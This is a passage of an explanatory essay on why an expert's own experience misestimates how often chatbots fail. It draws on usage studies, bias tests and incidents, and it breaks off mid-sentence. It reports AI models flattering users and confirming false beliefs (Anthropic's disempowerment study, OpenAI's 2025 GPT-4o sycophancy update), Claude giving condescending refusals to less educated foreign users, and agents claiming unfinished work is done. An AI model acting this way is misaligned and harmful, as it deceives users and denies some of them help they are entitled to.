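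- The model states something false with confidence, and the user accepts it.

Less common types include conversations that go round in circles and replies that contradict earlier ones.

The 79% includes failures that users may have noticed, so it is not the share they overlooked. When a user sees at once that an answer is useless and closes the window, the conversation looks the same as one in which the user was satisfied. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so the conversation could not show an objection to the answer. Among conversations with more than one turn, the invisible share was 50%.

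Users who continue a conversation may also leave their doubts out of it. One student in the study by Ojewale and colleagues sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. Nothing in the conversation pointed to a failure, but the student's accompanying note described the replies as "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time".

In the rerun with newer models, Potts and Sudhof found that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, and that the same three types were still the most common. But each test paired an old request with a single new reply, which the person who wrote the request never saw. Because these users could not react to the new replies, the rerun does not settle how much today's users notice. It is more useful as evidence of which problems persist. For example, replies that gave more than the user had asked for rose from 17.2% of the original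 answers to 27.9% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Agents make users' reactions an even poorer guide. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in its chat and office products took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, its tool for software work, the median session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt. A user who gives one instruction and collects the result has little opportunity to show dissatisfaction, however bad the result is.

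In the fluency study, each step up in fluency roughly doubled the odds that a failure was visible, with complexity and length held fixed, while each additional point of complexity cut those odds by more than a third. Experts who take on harder tasks therefore lose part of their advantage in noticing failures. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where running a program often exposes a mistake. A programmer who catches most errors at work may miss more of them when asking about history or health.

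### Knowing the subject

Recognising a failure also takes knowledge of the subject. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared people with and without that knowledge in a small study. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 each answered 30 questions that members of the public had posted on a medical forum. Five physicians and ten people without medical training rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written which.

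The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the three models. Physicians rated ChatGPT's answers highest for accuracy, completeness and conveying the right degree of urgency, and least likely to cause harm. Lay raters gave all three models similarly favourable scores. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete, but they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate.

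The contrast is suggestive but weaker than it sounds, because the two groups answered different questions. Physicians judged accuracy and potential harm, while lay raters judged how useful, understandable and trustworthy an answer seemed. Nobody asked the lay raters to find errors. The researchers also capped Claude's answers at 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words, but left the other two models on their default settings, which may have lowered Claude's score for completeness. And because the physicians rated answers on scales, a difference between models' scores doesn't necessarily mean that one model failed more often. The physicians flagged invented facts in at most one of the 150 ratings for each model.

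Even so, the result fits the earlier distinction between fluency and subject knowledge. The raters read answers to other people's questions, so the study doesn't measure how the way a patient asks affects the answer. In an Oxford medical trial, covered later with other tests on representative users, members of the public held the conversations themselves.

### Which way each habit biases the estimate

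Each mechanism pulls the expert's observed failure rate in a particular direction, compared with the rate across all users.

| What the expert does | Effect on the expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| Supplies context and states the goal clearly | Too low, because other users meet failures that this prevents |
| Attempts harder tasks within the same subject | Too high |
| Overlooks errors in polished work or unfamiliar subjects | Too low |
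| Counts only problems that remain at the end | Too low, because other users often stop at the first answer |

Noticing more failures than other people do is missing from the table because it only removes part of an underestimate.

The fluency study roughly illustrates how these effects can combine. About 33% of its 20,969 conversations contained a failure. If users had counted every failure they visibly reacted to, the most fluent would have estimated a failure rate of about 50% and the least fluent about 3.5%. The most fluent users would have overestimated the overall rate because their harder tasks outweighed the effects of better prompting and missed failures. The least fluent would have underestimated it by a factor of more than nine. These figures use a broad definition of failure and come from older models and reactions visible in the conversation. An expert whose tasks are no harder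 than average would be more likely to underestimate the rate.

An expert who keeps a log can measure part of this by grading the first reply and the final result separately. If 20 of 200 first replies contain a failure but only six conversations end with one, the expert's corrections fixed 14. Someone who asked the same questions and accepted the first answers would have been left with all 20, a failure rate of 10% instead of 3%. Their actual rate would probably be higher still, because their first messages would usually have given the model less information.

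## Allowing for the topics experts bring

A model may fail often on subjects that an expert never raises. In the invented three-topic example, the mix of topics alone made the expert's failure rate four times too low. Data from OpenAI and Anthropic can replace some of those invented numbers.

### What people use chatbots for

Programming is a small part of what people do with ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of use. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and workout plans, stayed at around 29%, according to a summary by United Nations University. Seeking information grew from 14% to 24%, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages.

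According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025. Someone who uses ChatGPT mostly for code therefore knows it mainly from a small category of its use. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total over the study period.

The same three topics still led in the second quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Multimedia use, such as making and analysing images, grew fastest and reached 7.8% of messages.

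These figures leave out much expert use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, excludes company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI warns that the data probably under-represents business and technical work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) adds that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Each topic's share of use, w in the earlier formula, therefore depends on which products the estimate covers.

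Claude's users are more technical. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic reported that tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat product. Personal use grew from 35% of conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays, so some of the growth in personal use may have been seasonal. It also says that new sign-ups from around February brought in more casual users.

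The mix also changes within a week. Anthropic's June edition reported that in spring 2026 personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. (If every day had the same number of conversations, that would average about 39%, but the newer figures also cover Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks, so we can't tell from them whether the growth continued.) At weekends people turned from business letters and slide decks to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. An expert who uses AI only during the working week misses much of this.

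### How the mix differs between new and long-standing users

Anthropic lists AI research, git operations (managing versions of code), revising manuscripts and raising money for a start-up among the tasks whose users had been with Claude longest on average. Requests for haikus, sports scores and party food ideas tended to come from newer users.

The two groups differ less than the lists suggest. People who had signed up a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. Even if every failure happened in a personal conversation, and all personal conversations were equally likely to contain one, the long-standing users would encounter only about 14% fewer failures, though two individuals can differ far more than that. "Personal" also covers both sports scores and troubled marriages, so the two groups may differ more in which personal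 matters they raise.

It also doesn't follow that people drop personal topics as they gain experience, because Anthropic compared different people in the same week, and its data again leave out anyone who had quit. Chatterji and colleagues found that most of the growth in non-work messages on ChatGPT came from existing users changing their habits.

OpenAI reports that six months after signing up, people have tried twice as many kinds of task as they had at the start. This is a running total, so it can't fall, and one attempt is enough to count. An expert who once asked for advice about a quarrel counts as having tried that kind of task, but has seen the model handle it in only one conversation.

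### Conversations that could distort beliefs, values or actions

The topic mix would hardly matter if models failed equally often on everything. Sharma and colleagues found very large differences between topics for one group of problems. They analysed a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for signs that Claude could disempower its users. In their sense, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, or leads them to judgments or actions that don't fit their own values. They defined three kinds of potential for this:

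- Reality distortion potential means that the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs about the world. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgment distortion potential arises when users hand their moral judgments to the AI, for instance by repeatedly asking whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential arises when users hand over decisions or actions that involve their values. Some users asked for every message to a love interest and apparently sent the text word for word.

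A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out conversations that looked irrelevant, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 conversations on a scale from none to severe. Anthropic published approximate rates for each level in its summary of the research.

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
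| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion is the most common kind at the two lower levels and the rarest at the severe level, so which kind is most common depends on the threshold. At least moderate potential for distortion appeared in 7,200 conversations for reality, 7,883 for value judgments and 13,172 for actions. Because a conversation can appear in more than one of these counts, the share of all conversations with at least moderate potential of some kind is between 0.9% and 1.9%, depending on the overlap.

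These rates are rough. In a check on 50 conversations, Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as a human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. One-level errors matter because mild cases are much more common than worse ones. If the model rated one in ten mild cases of reality distortion as moderate, about a third of the cases counted as moderate or severe would really be mild. The first screening step lowers the rates instead, because it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full procedure would have rated moderate or severe.

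### Potential and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues compare disempowerment potential to a patient's dependence on a doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, and so could harm the patient, but a good doctor doesn't. Similarly, someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message and sends it unchanged may be entirely happy with the result. A conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers could usually measure only the potential for disempowerment.

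They also searched for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), for action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), and for value judgments in none. For reality distortion, this is about a tenth of the conversations with at least moderate potential, and for action distortion, about a fiftieth.

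The true rates of harm are probably higher than this, because people who regret sending a message seldom go back to the chatbot to say so, and people who have come to believe something false don't know they have anything to report. Anyone using the study to estimate a failure rate therefore has to count either potential harm, which includes many conversations that hurt nobody, or visible harm, which leaves out much of the harm done.

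### Why users liked these conversations

Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on 563,612 Claude.ai conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had given a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. About 80% of ratings were positive. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion were rated positively more often than this average.

The most likely reason is that people got what they had asked for. Reality distortion most often came from sycophantic validation, in which the model gives users the agreement they want. Users asked questions like "am I wrong?" and seldom pushed back on the answer.

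Ratings fell below average when a conversation showed signs that the user's values or actions had actually been distorted. The method nearly guarantees this, since one of the main signs was the user expressing regret. But people who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still gave above-average ratings. The ratings are limited evidence, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Still, for this kind of failure, a high approval rating is no evidence that the model is doing well. In the earlier formula, d (the chance of noticing a failure) may be close to zero for the people most affected.

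### Why the rate rose in the feedback data

Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, which may explain part of the increase. But the rise continued over several months, and Sharma and colleagues think other causes probably contributed.

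A change in topics explains at most part of the increase in the rate. Conversations about high-risk subjects made up a growing share of the feedback, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Signs that users were in distress or otherwise vulnerable also increased. Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback.

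Better models could also have raised the rate indirectly. If Claude makes fewer basic errors, fewer people click the thumbs down to complain about them, and every other kind of conversation makes up a larger share of the feedback. In the monthly figures, the positive share of ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. If this happened only because complaints about basic errors disappeared, the share of every other kind of conversation would have grown by roughly 11%, for example from 3.0% to 3.3%. That is probably too little to explain a sharp increase by itself.

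### What a programmer would see

The study's rates by subject are its most useful part for correcting an expert's impression. Sharma and colleagues give rounded figures for moderate or severe potential of any kind: about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% each on society and culture and on healthcare and wellness, and under 1% on software development. The chart in Anthropic's summary shows slightly higher rates for the personal subjects and a rate near zero for software development.

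The table below applies the chart's values to a hypothetical programmer. It uses 0.1% in place of "near zero" and assigns each conversation to one subject, although in the study a conversation could belong to several.

| Subject | Moderate or severe potential | Share of the programmer's use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 0.1% | 90% | 0.090% |
| Business and finance | 1.2% | 8% | 0.096% |
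| Healthcare and wellness | 5.6% | 1% | 0.056% |
| Relationships and lifestyle | 9.5% | 1% | 0.095% |
| All | | 100% | 0.337% |

About 1 in 300 of the programmer's conversations would be of this kind. Across all the conversations in the study, the rate was between about 1 in 110 and 1 in 50, or roughly three to six times as high. For a person who talked to Claude only about relationships and health, in equal parts, it would be 1 in 13. Nearly half of the programmer's total comes from the 2% of their conversations that concern health or relationships.

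Anthropic did not publish rates of severe cases by subject. If severe cases follow the same pattern, a programmer's 2,000 conversations would include about 0.5 or 0.6 severe cases on average, and more likely than not would include none. The same number of conversations drawn from all users would include between 1.5 and 2.8 on average.

Even the programmer's figure may be too high, because the potential for distortion depends on the user as well as the subject. That potential was more common when people treated Claude as an authority or depended on it to get through the day. A programmer who is used to catching Claude's mistakes might discuss a break-up with it more sceptically than most people.

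The overall rate also depends on the share of conversations about software development, which was about 40% in the study. If that share were only 5%, closer to programming's share of ChatGPT messages, and the other subjects kept their relative sizes, the overall rate would rise by roughly half with no change in the model. So it would be a mistake to apply Claude's overall rate to a chatbot whose users rarely write code.

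The near-zero rate of reality distortion in programming doesn't measure how often Claude writes bugs, because the rating instructions explicitly excluded wrong calculations and incorrect code. A ranking of subjects by ordinary errors could look completely different, so it would be a worse mistake to conclude that Claude is safest at programming.

### Failures that casual users never see

Some experts spend most of their time on work that produces more failures than average. An agent that works alone for an hour can overwrite the wrong files, lose track of its instructions or report that a job is finished when it isn't, and none of these can happen to someone who asks for a recipe.

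The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index indicates how different this kind of use is. Claude Code users left more decisions to Claude than chat or Cowork users did, by 0.37 points on a five-point scale. About two-thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more on the same kinds of task. Opus, the most capable class of model in the comparison, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. These numbers describe what experts are exposed to, but estimating how often agents misbehave requires usage logs.

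Task length alone could make experts see a much higher failure rate than other users. Suppose that each step of a task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error that ruins the result. A question that takes one step then fails 0.1% of the time, and an agent run of 200 steps fails 18% of the time, since 1 − 0.999^200 is about 0.18. If agent runs make up 2% of all use and half of an expert's, the failure rate is about 0.46% for everyone and 9% for the expert. An expert who assumed their own rate was typical would overestimate the overall rate by a factor of 20. The gap would shrink if agents repaired their own errors, as real agents often can, or if use were measured in hours of work instead of runs.

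A heavy user of coding agents can thus overestimate how often models botch a task while underestimating how often they encourage a delusion. No single correction factor will fix both errors, so the expert has to estimate each type of failure separately for each topic.

This works only for topics the expert has covered. Suppose the 2,000 conversations in the earlier example had no severe failures, but only 20 of them were personal. The upper bound on the failure rate in personal conversations is then about 14%. If such conversations make up a tenth of all use, they could add as much as 1.4 percentage points to the overall rate. That is about nine times the bound of 1 in 667 (0.15%) that the expert would get by treating all 2,000 conversations alike. Another 40 personal conversations without severe failures would cut that contribution to about 0.5 points, while another thousand conversations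 about code would not change it.

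## Allowing for who the user is and which product they get

Two people can send the same question to the same chatbot and get answers of different quality. The model may have inferred something about one of them from a stored profile, a dialect or a spelling mistake, or one of them may be using a weaker version of the product. Experts can't see this in their own conversations, because each expert is only one user and usually keeps the same settings. In the earlier formula, r for each topic is an average over everyone who raises it, and an expert's own rate can differ from that average even when the questions are identical.

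### Adding a biography to a test question

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, asked three models from 2024 the same multiple-choice questions as different users. They put a short first-person biography before each question and varied the education, English proficiency and country of origin it described. They used 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, and also asked every question without a biography.

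The table gives the percentage of science questions that each model answered correctly. Within each country, the two biographies differed only in education.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| More educated, US | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| More educated, Iran | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Less educated, US | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Less educated, Iran | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

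For the less educated Iranian, Claude's failure rate rose sevenfold, from 4.4% to 30.7%. Low education alone raised it by about four points and Iranian origin alone by less than one, so most of the increase came from the combination. GPT-4's failure rate barely changed. Llama 3 lost accuracy with every biography in the table, including the well-educated American's, so the extra text may have hurt its accuracy more than the traits did.

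Some of Claude's failures were refusals. Across all the experiments, it declined to choose an answer to 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a user biography. In many cases it answered the same question correctly for somebody else. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those given to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users.

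The size of the effect depends heavily on how the biography is worded. With a second set of biographies, the pattern was the same, but Claude scored about 80% for less educated Iranians instead of 69%. It scored 83 to 85% for less educated Chinese users and about 92% for less educated Americans. Because wording matters this much, running one biography through a thousand questions gives only weak evidence about other people with the same traits, just as one user's 2,000 conversations are weak evidence about other users.

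The effect may even be reversed in other models. In *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), a small medical model predicted drug side effects more accurately for imaginary users with little education than for those with postgraduate degrees.

Even a large effect on one group can be hard to see in the overall rate. Suppose that 5% of users experienced Claude's 30.7% failure rate and everyone else experienced 4.4%. The overall rate would be 5.7%. An expert in the other 95% would underestimate the overall rate by about a quarter, and the rate for the affected group by a factor of seven.

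### Stating an identity and sounding like it

Because only the biography changed, these results are good evidence that a model can treat people differently based on the information it has about them. They are weaker evidence about how it treats real people, who seldom describe themselves before asking a science question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that the nearest everyday equivalent is ChatGPT's memory, which stores personal details across conversations. GPT-4 also wrote many of the biographies, some after being asked for someone "very uneducated", and language models tend to exaggerate such characters. A real person with little schooling might also phrase the question differently, which the test did not allow for.

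Models can react differently when a person's identity is stated than when only their language suggests it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models such as GPT-4 described African Americans positively when the text mentioned race, but made negative judgments when only dialect implied it.

In their own experiment, Haq and Saldías asked two small open models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Each request either stated an identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), used African American English or Singaporean English, or was in plain standard English. Qwen3-VL 8B never refused, but Gemma 3 12B often failed to complete the sentence, usually asking for the full prompt instead. Of Gemma's responses, 1,743 were counted as refusals, but only 38 of those were outright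 refusals.

Based on the published counts, these evasions made up about 29% of Gemma's replies when the user claimed to be Black, and an average of 19% when the user claimed to be White or Singaporean. The figure was 5% for prompts in African American English, 4% for plain standard English and under 1% for Singaporean English.

Haq and Saldías interpret the low refusal rates for dialect as a "jailbreak" that bypasses the model's safety training. But standard English prompts were refused about as rarely as those in African American English, so the introductory sentence is a more likely cause of most of the difference. They also used only one fixed sentence for each dialect. Failure rates estimated from tests with stated biographies may exaggerate how often real members of a group meet refusals.

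Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the biography test on the successors to its three models, so it is unclear whether current Claude models still do worse for less educated foreign users. The factor of seven is evidence of what can happen, but experts shouldn't use it as a correction for a 2026 model.

### Dialect, second-language English and other languages

Newer models still show a gap in accuracy between dialects. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite multiple-choice questions using the grammar of six English dialects. On three tests, GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower in African American English than in standard American English, and 1.6 to 3.1 points lower in Singaporean English.

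Pan and colleagues also report reductions of up to 20%, but that figure counts only the questions a model had answered correctly in standard English. A model that guesses gets some of those right by luck and will miss some of them on any second attempt. Gemma 2B scored 34.1% on the hardest test in both standard and Singaporean English, but it shows a loss of 21.6 points if we count only the questions it had answered correctly in standard English.

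*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, August 2026) tested eight newer or larger models on 1,200 questions in mathematics, logic, planning and programming. All eight scored lower overall in African American English than in standard English. When GPT-5.5 reasoned step by step, it failed on 12.0% of questions in African American English and 8.9% in standard English. The gap hasn't closed, but the 2025 study used different questions, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether it has narrowed.

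Second-language users may lose more, though the size of the loss is harder to judge. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real writing requests in Chinese and had a model translate them into English at different levels of proficiency. They collected replies from 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had another model grade the replies out of five. Replies scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher when one aspect of the English was one level better on a four-level scale. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher.

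The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their replies. Poor organisation and limited vocabulary carried over more often, so someone who asks for help because their written English is weak may get a weaker text back. However, the grader also had a good translation of the original Chinese request. If the weaker translation given to the model had dropped a detail, the model lost marks for leaving it out. People who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning, so some of the measured loss probably comes from missing information rather than clumsy English.

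Safety results are mixed for people who write in languages other than English. *LSR* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. With only 14 requests per language, the gap between English and Yoruba could be chance. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) used adversarial prompts and found that GPT-5.1 was less safe in Hausa than in English, but Claude Opus 4.5 was safer in Hausa.

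These tests measure how models handle harmful requests, not how often ordinary Hausa speakers get a bad answer. But they are a reason not to assume that a model's record in English holds for the many users who write in other languages.

### Typos and tone in medical questions

Small differences in writing can also change the medical advice a model gives. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (*The Medium is the Message*, 2025) took patients' messages and health questions from Reddit and changed details that should not matter to a doctor. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone anxious or dramatic, or added typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks or unusual capitalisation. Four models, including GPT-4, then advised whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician or have a test.

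Models don't always give the same advice twice, so the researchers measured how often it changed when they repeated the original message. When they altered the message, advice about managing at home changed about 7 percentage points more often than this baseline. Models also recommended self-care about 5 points more often to patients they had previously told not to rely on it. A dramatic tone had the largest effect. Typos made the advice less consistent but did not clearly increase recommendations of self-care.

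Gourabathina and colleagues found that the advice's overall accuracy stayed about the same, even though more patients who needed care were told to stay at home. An overall failure rate would have hidden this because it counts a missed emergency and an unnecessary appointment equally.

In simulated conversations, where the models had to reach a diagnosis, accuracy fell by about 7 points. It fell by a similar amount for typos, capital letters and a swapped gender, so the drop is hard to attribute to any one feature of the writing. Something common to all the altered versions may have contributed.

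A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also tests how doctors respond to the same changes, which the first study did not. Ten physicians and five models gave advice on cases with altered gender or tone. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the patient's tone became dramatic, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points.

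The rewriting may have accidentally changed the medical facts in some messages, so the researchers looked separately at cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after the rewrite. On these cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and that of DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller open model, fell by 14.2 points.

The errors also reversed direction. In the 2025 study the altered messages led to too little care, while in the 2026 follow-up most models recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did, and often even more when the messages were altered. The two studies used different models and grading procedures, so an expert can't apply a single adjustment for a patient's tone to both. All the models came out in 2025 or earlier, and the follow-up did not include typos.

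### Free plans, paid plans and reasoning

AI companies commonly reserve their strongest models, or heavy use of them, for paying customers, so an expert who pays may be judging a different model from the one most people use under the same brand name. The mix of models also varies by product. Opus handles a much larger share of sessions in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and office products.

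Yang's results give a rough idea of how much the choice of model and the amount of reasoning can affect the failure rate. Yang tested GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.5 mini, and prompted each either to reason step by step or to answer directly. These were the results.

| Model and prompt | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, step by step | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.5, direct answer | 36.7% | 40.4% |
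| GPT-5.5 mini, step by step | 9.9% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.5 mini, direct answer | 42.8% | 46.8% |

Reasoning removed about three-quarters of the failures in standard English. Dialect raised the failure rate by three or four percentage points in every row, and using the smaller model raised it by one point with reasoning and six without. For GPT-5.5, reasoning narrowed the dialect gap from 3.7 points to 3.1 but widened it in relative terms. Speakers of African American English had 10% more failures than speakers of standard English without reasoning, and 35% more with it.

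An expert who always uses the strongest model with reasoning could badly misjudge how often a product fails if other users get quick answers from a smaller model. Suppose 80% of conversations match the conditions in the table's last row and 20% match those in its first, all in standard English. The overall failure rate is then 36.0%, about four times the expert's 8.9%. If the smaller model handles only 30% of conversations, the overall rate is 19.1%, about twice the expert's.

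The gap between real free and paid plans is probably smaller than this. Yang controlled the reasoning through the prompt, whereas a chatbot on a free plan may work through a problem in its reply without being told to. Much of the difference came from planning problems, on which GPT-5.5 failed 3.6% of the time with reasoning and 82.7% without. On logic problems, the rates were 19.6% and 32.0%. Reasoning may not help at all with a request to shorten an email.

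To do this calculation for an actual product, you need the share of use on each plan and setting. You can't get that from a company's total number of users, or even from the share who pay, because paying users may send more messages. If 10% of users pay and each sends five times as many messages as a free user, paying users send 36% of all messages. The free plan then has a weight of 90% in a failure rate per user but only 64% in a rate per message.

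### Memory and personalised sessions

Even two people on the same plan may get different answers to the same question. ChatGPT can draw on saved details about a user, and Gemini can use their search history. Most published tests send each question to a model with no record of earlier conversations.

*The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared such tests with answers from real accounts. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each person logged in, pasted 13 prompts into the chatbot and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no user history.

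Nine prompts asked for recommendations, and on all nine, answers from real accounts varied more than answers from models without history. When asked to recommend companies, models without history named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in users' accounts, and Patagonia 91% of the time, compared with 37%. The other four prompts came from tests of knowledge and ethics. On one medical question, users collectively received all four possible answers, including some that never appeared in the tests without history.

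More varied recommendations are not failures, and four questions are far too few to estimate a failure rate. Wang and colleagues deliberately picked questions on which the models' answers already varied. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because a chat product may add its own instructions or search the web, which could change the answers even for someone with a new account.

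A second experiment isolates the effect of the user's history better, but with simulated users. Wang and colleagues gave the models either old conversations from WildChat or an invented user profile, followed by 514 exam-style questions. With this added material, Gemini sometimes scored lower than in any of its runs without it. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer after old conversations that it hadn't given in ten runs without history. Some of those answers would probably have appeared in another ten runs without history, so the 23% overstates the effect.

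Wang and colleagues suggest that a model could seem safe for children when tested without memory but become less safe as it builds up a history with a particular child. Their study of 13 prompts did not test this hypothesis. An adult's long record with a chatbot would be weak evidence either way, because the adult's questions and stored history would not resemble a child's.

An expert can measure part of the product's effect by resending 200 opening messages from the log, both from their own account and from a new account on the free plan, and grading the answers without knowing which account produced them. Both accounts should receive the messages on the same day, since the model may have changed since the original conversations. The difference in failure rates depends only on the messages where one account fails and the other doesn't. If the free account alone fails on 16 and the expert's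 account alone fails on four, the free account's failure rate is six percentage points higher. A split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time if the two accounts were equally reliable. Because both accounts receive the expert's wording, the comparison doesn't measure the effects of dialect, typos or limited English.

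## Using expert testers and red teams to find failures

How often a model fails for an expert is a poor guide to how often it fails for everyone else, but someone who knows the model well may notice a kind of failure that nobody has defined yet. A company can't count that kind of failure until someone defines it. In 2025, people's impressions were a better warning of a fault than measurements were at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

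### An update that users liked and some testers doubted

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's test sets for skills and behaviour. OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other people's, and those users seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

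OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted well, and later called the launch the wrong decision. The rollout finished on a Friday, and the problem was clear by Sunday. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made it more agreeable. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on it. Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem in Claude's feedback data, where conversations that could distort users' beliefs received above-average ratings. None of the other tests OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy.

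The testers' unease was a reason to investigate, but OpenAI could not estimate from it how many conversations would go wrong. To estimate a failure rate from such a hunch, a company has to collect the replies that caused it, write a definition that fits them, and count the matching replies in a random sample of users' conversations. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgments, even when A/B tests look good.

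Hindsight may make the testers look more reliable than they are, because people rarely write post-mortems about vague worries that came to nothing. Suppose one update in six is bad, and testers feel uneasy about every bad update and half of the good ones. Only two in seven of the updates that made them uneasy would then be bad. That would justify another week of testing, but not cancelling every update that feels slightly wrong.

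### Why users' complaints conflicted

In August and early September 2025, Claude users began reporting worse or inconsistent answers. At first this looked like normal variation. Anthropic eventually found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

| Bug | Models affected | Timing |
|---|---|---|
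| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | Worst hour on 31 August, with 16% of requests affected |
| Misconfigured servers that corrupted replies | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| The same misconfiguration | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

Someone using Opus 4.1 might therefore have received corrupted replies on 27 August and normal ones on 30 August, while a colleague using Sonnet 4 still had trouble. The two could have disagreed about whether Claude was broken even if both described their own experience accurately. Anthropic said that the confusing mix of reports "didn't point to any single cause".

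The share of users affected could also have differed greatly from the share of requests. Suppose everyone sent ten requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. If each request had an independent 16% chance of being affected, 83% of users would have encountered the bug at least once. If the system instead sent all of a user's requests to the same server, the bug would have affected every request from 16% of users and none from the other 84%.

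Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and better tools for investigating complaints, which suggests that its existing tests were not good enough at isolating such faults. It had similar trouble in spring 2026, when users complained that Claude Code had become worse. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes:

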